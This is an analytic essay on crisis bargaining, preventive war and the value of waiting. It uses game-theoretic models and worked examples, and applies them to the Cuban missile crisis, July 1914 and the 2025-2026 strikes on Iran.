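Their proof that mutual optimism cannot cause war needs two assumptions: that war happens only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can always choose a peaceful settlement whose terms do not depend on how the two behaved during the crisis. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject both. They argue that if a state satisfied with the status quo could always prevent war by insisting on more talks, it would never need to concede anything, and a dissatisfied rival would be stuck with a peace worse than fighting. In their own model, war occurs when the satisfied state thinks its rival is probably weak enough to accept a low offer, but the rival is strong. In their view, mutual optimism leads to war through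 Fearon's trade-off.

Their model supports the claim that such wars are possible, but their use of the word "optimism" is strained. Suppose war costs each side a tenth of what is at stake, and the rival would win 75 percent of the time if strong and 25 percent if weak. The satisfied state should then make the low offer whenever it puts the chance of a strong rival below about 71 percent. At 70 percent, it would expect to win a war only 40 percent of the time, yet by their definition it is optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, similarly object that this state is optimistic about its offer, not about the war. They also drop their earlier assumptions and let either side start a war alone. Mutual optimism is then neither necessary nor sufficient for war, which can break out even when both sides are pessimistic. One side's optimism matters more, because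 a single optimist who can start a war alone is enough to create some risk of one.

Much of this dispute is about what to call the cause of war. Neither Fey and Ramsay nor Slantchev and Tarar deny that private information can lead rational states to fight. A planner can learn from Fey and Ramsay that their own state's optimism is dangerous whatever the adversary believes, and from Slantchev and Tarar that a refusal may not remove that optimism. In Slantchev and Tarar's three-type version of the model, a state whose lowest offer is rejected can still be optimistic enough to prefer another low offer to one that would guarantee peace.

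The lesson of the dice game is also weaker if states have more than one reason to fight. Debs (2020) argues in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that a state may attack because it is highly resolved, even if it expects to lose. He thinks Russia did so in 1914. When Russia mobilised, its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. An enemy that seems eager to fight may have good intelligence or may care a great deal about the dispute, and its rivals cannot easily tell which.

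In the strike example, suppose the planner makes a demand before deciding whether to strike, and the adversary refuses. If adversaries refuse 90 percent of the time when they can retaliate and 30 percent of the time when they cannot, the refusal lowers the chance of a successful strike from 92 to 79 percent. Striking would then lose 12.8 on average, so the planner should hold fire. But if adversaries that cannot retaliate are determined enough to refuse 80 percent of the time, the planner cannot tell whether a refusal reflects resolve or capacity, and it is almost useless as evidence that the adversary can retaliate. The chance of success falls only to 91 percent, and striking still gains 0.2 on average.

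### What can waiting teach?

A planner learns about resolve only if a resolute adversary would behave differently from an irresolute one. During a quiet pause the two may behave the same way, and talk may not help either. Fearon proves that if the adversary loses nothing by making an announcement, it will say whatever is likely to bring the smallest demand, so the planner learns nothing and the risk of war does not change.

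In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because the Germans knew Russia had reason to bluff, and the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, partly because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, and by then Austria and Germany had gone too far to back off easily. Options had narrowed during the weeks of waiting, and Germany still had not learned what it most needed to know, which was how Russia and Britain would respond.

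Actions such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking leaders' reputation at home are more informative, because an irresolute state may be unwilling to take them. But the most revealing actions often create a real risk of war, so learning from them carries some danger for the planner. Actions can also mislead. Kenkel and Schram (2024) find that resolved states take greater risks in a pure contest of nerves, but may choose less risky measures when they can also compete at lower levels of conflict. A planner that took a mild response for weakness could then be facing a resolved adversary.

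Offers and counteroffers are a safer source of information. In Fearon's model, war follows as soon as the adversary rejects an offer. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008), let the adversary make a counteroffer. If the dissatisfied state is patient enough, uncertainty in their model can delay agreement without causing war. They cite the Agadir crisis of 1911, in which Germany first demanded all of the French Congo but settled for considerably less without a fight.

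A simplified case shows why patience matters. Suppose the dissatisfied state now has $10 of the $100, could expect $30 from war, and could get $70 by making its own proposal in the next round. Let δ be the weight it gives to the future. Waiting is better than fighting if:

10(1 − δ) + 70δ > 30, or **δ > 1/3**

An insecure leader, slow communications or an enemy gathering allies can make a state unwilling to wait. Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest that mediators could help by shortening the time between offers. Their result shows only that patient bargaining can keep the peace. The model also has equilibria in which a low offer leads to war, however patient the two sides are. Leventoğlu and Tarar consider the peaceful equilibria more plausible when both kinds exist.

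Fighting can reveal information about an adversary, because a government that bluffs in negotiations cannot fake the result of a battle. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models states that bargain while they fight, but even in this model, making and rejecting offers reveals more than the battlefield does. Slantchev later corrected an error in his proposition that delay lasts just long enough to reveal one side's private information, so the model is a weak guide to how long learning takes. States sometimes learn too little from talks before the fighting starts. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel 2018) cites the weeks between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Afghanistan, when the United States tried and failed to reach a settlement that would have kept the Taliban in power.

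A probe is a limited step that a planner takes partly to see how the adversary reacts. In the bargaining example, a probe that revealed the adversary's resolve would raise the planner's average from $72 to $81. It would be worth trying if its chance of starting a war were below about 18 percent. If war would cost the planner $200, the limit would be 9 percent, and at $2,000 it would be about 1 percent. A probe can therefore be worth trying in an ordinary dispute but too dangerous in a nuclear one.

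### Cuba in 1962

The American blockade of Cuba was such a probe. The White House recording from 16 October shows Kennedy leaning towards an air strike on the missiles. He chose the blockade instead and kept the strike in reserve. On 27 October, the day before the settlement, General Taylor passed on the Joint Chiefs' proposal for air strikes and an invasion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). Kennedy was not interested in discussing it and was considering a settlement in which he would promise not to invade Cuba and trade away the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

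The blockade gave Kennedy mixed evidence about Soviet resolve. Ships carrying parts of the missile division turned back on 25 October instead of challenging it. But Kennedy had wanted to see whether work on the missiles would stop, and it did not. That day, McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, urgently asked for ways to tighten the blockade, because officials feared that the situation would become "static." Two days later, all 24 launchers were ready to fire. A planner's conclusion about whether Khrushchev was backing down would have depended on whether it watched the ships or the missile sites.

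American officials did not know during the crisis that Soviet forces in Cuba had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, the fact that mattered most to an invasion. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 were for short-range Luna rockets and six were bombs for aircraft. The Soviet force also numbered about 42,000 to 43,000 troops, far more than American intelligence had estimated. American intelligence did not detect any nuclear warheads on the island. Analysts saw Luna launchers on 25 October, but planners discounted the possibility that they had nuclear warheads. Planners also mistook the cruise missiles, some of them 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo, for conventional coastal defences.

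The Soviet battlefield nuclear warheads left Cuba on 1 December 1962. American officials learned of them only in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the Soviet deployment, shocked McNamara by revealing them at a conference in Havana. On 2 November 1962, Taylor had told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if no such weapons were used, but Taylor had no basis for estimating casualties in a nuclear battle.

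Whether Soviet commanders would have used these weapons is less certain. They needed codes from Moscow to fire the long-range missiles, but they could physically fire the tactical ones without them. In September, the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order allowing the commander in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if he could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. Gribkov and other veterans said that Malinovsky had given commanders this permission orally before they left for Cuba. On 22 October, Moscow told its forces to prepare to repel an invasion but excluded the nuclear warheads, and on 27 October it forbade any use of tactical nuclear weapons without its order.

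The National Security Archive treats the ban as indirect evidence that commanders had expected to use the weapons, and concludes that they would in all likelihood have fired them in the first salvo against an American landing. That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. Moscow would have had little reason to issue the ban if it had been sure that nobody would fire without permission, but the orders of 22 and 27 October also show that it wanted to keep control. The documents do establish that the commanders had the weapons, may have had permission to use them, and would have been under attack with their communications at risk. For a planner considering an invasion, even a modest chance of nuclear use under those conditions would have been enough to change the assessment of whether to invade.

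Kennedy's restraint therefore paid off without the lesson that would have justified it best. Quasi-option value cannot explain this, since delay did not reveal the warheads. Delay was useful because it gave Khrushchev time to give way and both leaders time to find terms. The strike example can include this. Suppose that waiting teaches the planner nothing about its strike, but that there is some chance, s, that the adversary backs down and the planner gains 10 without fighting. If the adversary does not back down, the planner can still strike for an average of 1.2. Waiting is then worth:

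10s + 1.2(1 − s) − 0.5 = 0.7 + 8.8s

This is more than the 1.2 from striking now if s is above about 6 percent. A planner that cannot discover what its adversary is hiding may still do better by waiting if the adversary has a reasonable chance of changing its mind.

The best example of learning by waiting came from the Soviet side, after the public crisis was over. The agreement of 28 October did not mention the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and on 8 November Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy in Havana, proposed training the Cubans and gradually handing the remaining weapons over to them. Castro then ordered his air defences to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that the country had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan concluded that Moscow could not control its ally, and on 22 November he told Castro that the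 Soviet Union would take the warheads back. Because the transfer was to be gradual, the Soviets could still cancel it when they learned how Castro would behave.

### Luck and the dangers of the blockade

McNamara later said that luck had prevented nuclear war. His case rests on events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev chose. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to bring a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain considered firing it. On this view, the crisis ended well because a few people far from Washington and Moscow held back, and a planner that copied Kennedy's choices might not be as lucky.

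The blockade added to these dangers. Standard naval rules let local commanders use force against a ship that refused a search, so Kennedy and his advisers had to supervise the operation closely to prevent a premature boarding. When the blockade took effect, the American bomber command went to Defcon 2, the alert level just below nuclear war, for the only time in the Cold War. The delay also helped the Soviets prepare. On the nights of 26 to 28 October, their troops unloaded more tactical warheads from a ship in port, so an invasion at the end of the month could have met a larger nuclear force than one a week earlier.

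These risks count against waiting. If waiting in the strike example also brings a 1 percent chance of an accidental war, with a loss of 100 to the planner, then waiting is better than striking only if the adversary's chance of backing down is above about 17 percent, instead of 6 percent. A planner that treats a blockade or an alert as a safe pause will therefore wait too readily. But the accidents of 27 October do not make the air strike look safer, because if it had led to the invasion that McNamara feared, the outcome would have depended on the restraint of officers who had nuclear weapons and were under fire.

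## What if waiting closes options too?

The case for waiting assumes that the planner will still have its options later. An adversary can remove them by attacking first, moving its weapons out of reach, or becoming too strong to attack. If that danger is great enough, striking at once is the more cautious choice. Leaders have made this argument for centuries, and Silverstone (2016) observes in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* that advocates of preventive war have always claimed to act in self-defence.

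Preventive war is an attack on a rival that may become dangerous later, while preemption is an attack on an enemy that is about to attack. General Taylor's "last chance" argument for bombing the missiles in Cuba was a case for prevention. The opportunity he saw had partly passed a week later, when the launchers were ready to fire.

### Striking before the other side does

A missile at a known location may be useful only if its owner fires first, because an enemy attack could destroy it. The owner therefore has reason to launch as soon as it expects an attack, a predicament strategists call "use them or lose them." The enemy can work this out too, which gives it more reason to attack early. Both sides can reach this point even if neither wants a war.

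Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how an advantage in striking first can leave no settlement that holds. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would destroy $20 of it. Each state wins 65 percent of the wars it starts and 35 percent of those the other starts. Attacking is worth 0.65 × $80, or $52, to each state, and no division of $100 gives both sides $52. A war would leave them with $20 less between them, but neither can bind itself not to attack, which is why Powell calls this a commitment problem. If the attacker won only 60 percent of the time, attacking would be worth $48 and an even split would hold.

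In the strike example, let h be the chance that the adversary attacks during the one period of waiting, at a loss of 100 to the planner. If no attack comes, the planner learns the truth as before and strikes only if the strike will work. Waiting is now worth:

(1 − h) × 10p − 100h − 0.5

Striking now is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), so waiting is better only if:

**(1 − p) × 100 > 0.5 + h × (100 + 10p)**

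The new term on the right is the danger of delay, which includes the gain the planner forfeits if the adversary attacks first. When p is 0.92, the left side is 8 and the right side is 0.5 + 109.2h, so an h of about 6.9 percent cancels the advantage of waiting.

| Chance of success | Average loss that waiting avoids | Highest h at which waiting is still better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 47.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 8.7% |
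| 92% | 8 | 6.9% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5% |

A planner that is 99 percent sure its strike will succeed should launch it if it sees even a 1 percent chance that the adversary will attack first. A larger gain from success now favours striking sooner, although it made no difference when the only loss from waiting was 0.5. If a successful strike gained 50 instead of 10, the limit at p = 0.92 would fall from 6.9 to 5.1 percent, because the planner would have more to lose by letting the adversary move first.

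These figures depend on several assumptions, most importantly that a successful strike permanently removes the danger from this adversary. The example also assumes that the danger lasts for one period, after which the planner knows the truth. If the planner had only a one-in-four chance of learning the truth in each period, and faced the same danger every time, the limit would drop to about 1.5 percent per period. Slow intelligence did little harm when waiting was safe, but here it is nearly as serious a problem as a hostile adversary.

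It matters less which adversaries would attack. If only adversaries with vulnerable forces would strike first, the planner should wait as long as the chance that such an adversary strikes first is below 7.4 percent.

The example also treats h as a fact about the adversary, when it depends partly on what the adversary expects of the planner. Suppose both sides face the choice in the strike example, so each should wait while it puts the chance of an attack below 6.9 percent. If each sees a 3 percent chance that the other is set on war, and otherwise expects it to be patient, both will wait. But if each expects the other to strike out of fear, both will strike, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. Schelling called the second situation the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Powell thinks it is a weak explanation of war at best, because both sides would do better in the peaceful outcome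 and nobody has a compelling theory of why they would end up striking instead. The danger still matters to a planner in a crisis, because an alert or a rumour could be enough to change what each side expects.

### Races between investors and between states

Economists who combine option value with game theory have found a similar pressure in business. Suppose an opportunity is worth 2 to whoever takes it in the first week, 4 in the second, and so on up to 10 in the fifth, and that a firm beaten to it gets only 1. A firm with no rival waits until the fifth week. A firm that expects its rival to wait that long does better to move in the fourth, so the rival moves in the third, and the reasoning continues until both want to move in the first week, when the opportunity is worth 2 instead of 10. Mason and Weeds find that competition to move first can eliminate the value of waiting through this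 kind of undercutting.

War may not follow the same pattern. Gauthier (2024), in *The Risk of War*, models two countries and a common resource whose value fluctuates at random. One country can seize the resource first, and the other can then go to war for it. Both are inclined to preempt, yet Gauthier concludes that war may be delayed indefinitely. This is probably because moving first brings a country a war as well as the resource, whereas a firm that moves first just wins a market. Rivalry erodes option value most when the first mover can expect to keep what it takes. In a nuclear crisis, that means when it expects its disarming strike to succeed.

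### A rival that is catching up

According to Powell, preventive war has the same logic as preemption, except that the shift in power comes from growth or rearmament instead of from giving up the first blow. Suppose two states divide $100 every year, and a war would give the winner everything but permanently destroy a fifth of it. The declining state would win a war 70 percent of the time this year but only 30 percent from next year on. Fighting now would get it an average of 0.7 × $80 = $56 a year.

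Next year the rising state will be able to secure $56 a year by fighting, so it will leave the declining state no more than $44. Today it can promise a better deal, but the declining state knows that the rising state will have reason to break the promise once it is stronger. Even an offer of the whole $100 for this year is not enough to keep the declining state from fighting now if it values each year at least about 79 percent as much as the year before.

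Powell states the general condition as follows. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting, B the total there is to divide, and δ the weight they give to the next period. Bargaining breaks down if:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus that the two states save by not fighting. If d is the share that war destroys and both states are very patient, the condition in this example is that the odds shift by more than d/(1 − d). When war destroys a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points, and the shift here is 40.

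This objection to waiting is harder to answer than any that depends on ignorance. Neither state in the example is uncertain about anything, so the declining state learns nothing by waiting and only gets weaker. Learning can also favour war. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and eventually learned that it would rather fight than satisfy him. Powell adds that a state may attack even when power is not shifting, if maintaining the forces to deter a rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. The equivalent in the strike example would be a planner that loses 0.5 in every period and never learns enough to stop.

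If a nuclear war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, d/(1 − d) is greater than 1. No shift in the odds can be that large, so under this condition fear of decline alone could not justify such a war between patient states. But a planner expects little destruction if they believe a disarming strike will succeed, or if the rival has no nuclear weapons yet. The argument for preventive war is therefore most tempting just before a rival acquires a bomb.

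### Weapons programmes that nobody can see

A rival has good reason to hide such a programme. Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in their 2014 article *Known Unknowns* that a visible programme should not lead to war, because the threat of a preventive attack would deter the rival from starting it. A hidden programme is more dangerous because the rival may hope to finish the bomb before anyone can stop it, and a planner that fears this may attack without conclusive evidence.

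Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. Suppose a planner would lose 100 if its rival secretly acquired a bomb and 10 by fighting a war to prevent it. The planner should attack once it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 10 percent. At that level of suspicion, nine out of ten of the states it attacks have no programme. If it would lose 50 by fighting, it would need to be at least 50 percent sure.

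Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States could not rule out a hidden Iraqi nuclear programme, and its leaders expected to win with little loss of life or money. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by the time the invasion began in March. American search teams found none afterwards. The theory explains how a rational government could attack on such evidence, but that explanation does not justify the decision. The war took far more lives and money than its planners had expected, so they should have demanded stronger evidence, and continuing the inspections was a way to get it.

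Delay does not always bring evidence, however. Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state watching a rival whose nuclear programme has two stages. The state only occasionally receives reports about which stage the programme has reached. Suppose the programme has a 20 percent chance in each period of reaching the second stage, and once there, a 10 percent chance in each period of producing a weapon, which everyone would notice. After a report that the programme is still in its first stage, the watching state should put the chance that it has moved on at 18 percent after one period without news, 43 percent after three and 59 percent after five. Each period without news makes tolerating the programme less attractive, and an attack may eventually become the best response. A new report that the programme is still in its first stage returns the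 estimate to zero.

Silence is less alarming if the first stage is slow and the second fast. With chances of 5 and 20 percent per period, suspicion never rises above about 21 percent, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably have produced a weapon by now. Bas and Coe's model suggests that inspections both inform the planner and keep the window open, by repeatedly removing the suspicion that would otherwise build up.

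### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders. The United States then bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the tunnels at Isfahan. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (Brewer, 2026) describes why waiting looked dangerous to Israel. Iranian scientists had begun modelling, metallurgical work and explosives research that could help them build a bomb, and had reportedly started to explore a crude device that would take less time to build. Israel also feared that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles. Iran was also unusually exposed. Israeli strikes in October 2024 had destroyed its most capable air defences, and its allies in Lebanon and Syria had been weakened or overthrown. A planner could reasonably doubt that such a good opportunity would last.

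There was also a strong case for waiting. American and Israeli intelligence agencies agreed that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the danger was a few months to a year away. Brewer thinks Israel's intelligence was probably good enough for it to be confident of detecting a rush to build a bomb before Iran could finish. That confidence made attacking easier, but it was also a reason to hold off, because a planner who expects to see the decisive step in time to prevent it loses little by waiting.

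Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute argued before the strikes that the talks under way between Washington and Tehran showed that other means were available. He also admitted that nobody could say when waiting should end. A state cannot wait for its enemy to test a weapon, because an unsuccessful attack would then risk a nuclear reply. If it waits until the enemy is weeks from a bomb, it needs a level of certainty in its intelligence that is extremely hard to achieve. It may be tempted to act earlier to be safe, but a state that does this consistently will end up bombing peaceful reactors.

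The strikes did great damage but apparently left most of the enriched uranium that had caused the alarm. Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) describes widespread destruction of Iran's centrifuge facilities. But before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) reports that the United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Western powers believed most of it was intact. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, thought the attack had upset a dangerous status quo but could strengthen either side of Iran's debate over building a bomb. Advocates could cite the attack as a reason to build one,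 and opponents could cite how easily Israel had penetrated the programme.

The strikes also cut off a source of information. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began around that morning, according to the dates in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that by February 2026 satellite images showed regular activity at the sites that nobody outside Iran could explain. In Bas and Coe's terms, the attack ended the reports that could have reset suspicion to zero.

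On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale. President Donald Trump spoke of "eliminating imminent threats" in an address printed in Fortune's *Trump urges Iranians to take over your government* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association, an American official told reporters the same day that there was no imminent threat from nuclear weapons. Brewer attributes the attack to Iran's weakness, the protests there early in the year and concern that it was rebuilding its forces.

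Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a reason close to the h in the strike example. He said Washington knew that Israel was going to attack and that Iran would respond against American forces. "If we stood and waited for that attack to come first," he said, casualties would be much higher (ABC News, 2026). He said Iran's response would be automatic because it had already delegated the orders to its field commanders.

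If Israel was certain to attack and Rubio was right about Iran's orders, h was close to 100 percent and waiting made little military sense. But the danger came from an ally's plan, a situation that Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) calls "double preemption." Washington could also have pressed Israel to hold off. Brewer finds that American opposition was the chief reason Israel spared the main nuclear sites in October 2024. A planner that treats an ally's decision as fixed may conclude that it is running out of time to act when it still has a choice. Rubio said that Iran's rapid retaliation proved his point, but the retaliation showed only what Iran would do after an attack. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied that there had never been an Iranian threat and that this was a "war of choice," The Jerusalem Post reported.

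Nine months later, the war had not settled the nuclear question. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, which soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz, and that they were still deadlocked on 1 December. Gulf states said Iran had hit them with more than 7,000 missiles and drones. In Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a senior European official said the campaign had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it." Other officials said much of the enriched uranium was probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. But an American official said economic pressure was devastating Iran and made major combat unnecessary.

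Most of these judgments come from anonymous officials, the war is not over, and nobody knows how far Iran would have got without the war. But the uranium seems to have survived two campaigns, and inspectors know less about it than they did before the first campaign.

The United States is now waiting while it blockades Iran by sea, and the blockade limits how long Iran can wait. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat who negotiated with Tehran, expects Iran to escalate eventually if the blockade stays, "because they can't last." Economic pressure lets the United States put off its own decision, but it also gives Iran a reason to act before the United States decides.

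### Making it safer to wait

A planner can reduce h, most reliably with survivable forces such as missile submarines at sea. An adversary that had the payoffs in the strike example and did not fear an attack would strike only if it thought its chance of disarming the planner was above 90.9 percent. Even an adversary that feared an attack would usually hold back. If it gave its own strike a 50 percent chance of success, striking first would make sense only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 47 percent.

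The more vulnerable an adversary is, the easier it is to disarm and the more reason it has to shoot first. A planner who hunts for the adversary's missiles improves the odds of a successful strike but also raises h. Reconnaissance can therefore provide the information that justifies waiting while also making it too dangerous to wait. Keeping strike forces visibly out of position may be the only way to lower h quickly, since nobody can build submarines during a crisis.

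Launch on warning is a different answer to vulnerability, in which a state fires its missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This saves the missiles from destruction on the ground and may deter an enemy that hoped to catch them there. But an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, so leaders have minutes to decide, and the sensors can be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

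False alarms matter because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a crisis carries a 1 percent chance of attack, the sensors detect every attack, and there is also a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. When the alarm sounds, it is about as likely to be false as true, so a state that launches in response would start a nuclear war by mistake about half the time. Waiting half an hour would settle the question, but if the attack is real, the state would lose whatever it destroys on the ground. If enough of the state's forces would survive, it can decide after the attack, and the quasi-option value of that half-hour is very large.

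A reliable warning system also helps if the state uses it to disperse bombers or protect its leaders and does not tie launches to it. An adversary that knows the state can ride out an attack is also calmer, because it no longer has to fear a launch set off by a faulty sensor.

These measures do little about a rival that is merely growing stronger. The United States and Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, could both have retaliated if Iran had built a bomb and used it, but they attacked Iran anyway.

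### Has the window really been closing?

The planner's estimate of h is uncertain, and past estimates have often been too high or too early. Silverstone describes two times when German generals urged preventive war. In 1875, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, concluded that France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and that Germany would lose 100,000 more lives in that war than if it fought at once. In 1887, he and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, told the emperor that Russia was undoubtedly arming for immediate war. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, refused both times. Neither France nor Russia attacked, and Germany fought neither until 1914, when it had to fight both together. The generals had a point about the long run, but they underestimated how much time Germany had.

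North Korea is a better case for those who fear delay. In 1994, the American defense secretary, William Perry, urged President Bill Clinton to bomb the reactor site at Yongbyon, warning that the dangers would be greater in two or three years, when North Korea would be making a dozen bombs a year. North Korea did not conduct its first nuclear test until 2006, so the United States had much longer to act than Perry feared. It eventually lost the chance to stop the programme by force while North Korea had few or no bombs, but it also avoided a war in Korea whose toll nobody could foresee.

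A sense that time is running out is therefore weak evidence that it is. Advisers who want a strike have reason to stress the deadline, and a deadline written into a simulated crisis can create the same pressure. Small errors in estimating h can also change the decision, because the limit is only 6.9 percent. A planner that believes h is 10 percent will strike, but if h is actually 5 percent, it should have waited. If it cannot settle on any figure for h, it can't apply the rule and needs a way to choose under ambiguity.

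Bismarck accepted that Germany would win but thought victory would leave it less safe, because the rest of Europe would unite against it. The mere rumour of war in 1875 had led the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, to explore an alliance with Russia to contain Germany. Sullivan finds a similar result in Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The raid succeeded, but evidence that emerged after 2003 showed that it drove Saddam Hussein to begin a nuclear weapons programme, with ten times the scientists and money.

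Striking may not remove the danger. Let k be the chance that a successful strike leads to a later attack in which the planner loses 100. At p = 0.92, striking now is worth 1.2 − 92k, which is negative once k is above about 1.3 percent. Fear of an enemy first strike can still justify attacking, but only if the attack reduces the total danger. The planner therefore has to estimate the hatred and rearmament that will follow a strike as carefully as the risks of waiting.

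## Does keeping options open weaken a threat?

Keeping options open can weaken a threat, because an adversary that knows the planner can still back down may not believe the planner will fight. An extra option cannot hurt a planner whose only problem is ignorance, because the planner can leave it unused. An adversary changes this, because it acts on its prediction of which option the planner will take. Schelling argued that a side can therefore gain by giving up some of its choices, as long as the other side sees it do so.

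The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, argued that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually harms the threatener. He listed four ways to make a threat plausible anyway. The threatener can remove the option of backing down by binding itself irrevocably. It can also keep that option and put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational.

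### A threat with an exit

A simple crisis game, adapted from one in Slantchev's *Military Threats*, shows how the option to back down can hurt the side that has it. The planner holds a territory worth 10 to each side, and the adversary demands it. The planner can give it up or threaten war. If it threatens, the adversary can drop the demand or persist, and if the adversary persists, the planner must fight or back down. After a threat, whichever side backs down loses 2 in reputation. Each side has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 25 = −20 to each.

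| Outcome | Planner | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Planner gives up the territory at once | 0 | 10 |
| Planner threatens, adversary drops the demand | 10 | −2 |
| Planner threatens, adversary persists, planner backs down | −2 | 10 |
| Planner threatens, adversary persists, planner fights | −20 | −20 |

The adversary can see that if it persists, the planner will prefer −2 to −20 and back down. It will therefore ignore any threat, and the planner does best to give up the territory at once.

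Now suppose the planner removes its own option to back down, and the adversary sees this. Persisting would lead to war, so the adversary's best reply is to drop the demand and lose 2 instead of 20. The planner keeps the territory and is 10 better off than when it could back down.

A threat can work even if the adversary is not certain that the planner will fight. If the adversary puts the chance of a fight at q, persisting is worth 10(1 − q) − 20q, which is less than −2 once q is above 40 percent. If war were worth −1,000 to each side, as a nuclear war might be, the threshold would be about 1.2 percent. A planner can therefore keep the option of backing out and still make an effective threat if the adversary is unsure enough about what the planner will do, which is Ellsberg's third technique.

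Commitment is risky when the planner is unsure how the adversary will respond. Let r be the chance that the adversary will persist even against a planner that cannot back down, perhaps because it cares more about the territory than the planner thinks. Committing is worth 10(1 − r) − 20r, which is better than giving up the territory only if r is below 1/3. In the nuclear version, r has to be below about 1 percent.

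Committing is worth 7 in the original game when r is 10 percent. A planner that could seem committed while secretly keeping its exit would get 8.8, because it would back down whenever the adversary persisted. The difference of 1.8 is the value of being able to respond to what the adversary does, which a committed planner gives up to make its threat believable. Schelling's argument is therefore compatible with the economists' case for flexibility, because losing flexibility can be worthwhile if commitment changes the adversary's behaviour enough.

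### Three ways to be believed

A leader who *ties their hands* makes backing down more painful, usually by staking prestige in public. In the example, the planner would prefer to fight only if it added more than 18 to its loss from backing down, nearly twice what the territory is worth. In the nuclear version, it would have to add more than 998. Slantchev doubts that leaders can do this, since damage to national honour would have to seem worse than war.

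A leader can reverse such a commitment by breaking their word, but they then face the consequences that made the commitment believable. Slantchev cites historians who think Kennedy would probably have backed down in 1962, despite his public threats, if there had been no other way to avoid war. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, had less freedom to reverse course. In 1959 he had to disclose his correspondence with China about their disputed border, and the public outcry effectively committed him not to negotiate. His commitment was credible, but it led China to give up hope of a settlement and conclude that only force would work. China attacked on 20 October 1962.

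A planner *sinks costs* when it pays for something that only a resolved side would think worth buying. Suppose the territory is worth 48 to a resolved planner, which would rather fight (0.5 × 48 − 25 = −1) than back down and lose 2. The adversary cannot tell it from a planner that values the territory at 10. If the resolved planner spends 11 on a signal, the planner with the lower valuation will not copy it, because it would lose even if its bluff worked. Slantchev tentatively gives the example of American nuclear missiles in Western Europe during the Cold War, which were expensive to keep there but would not have changed the outcome of an all-out nuclear war.

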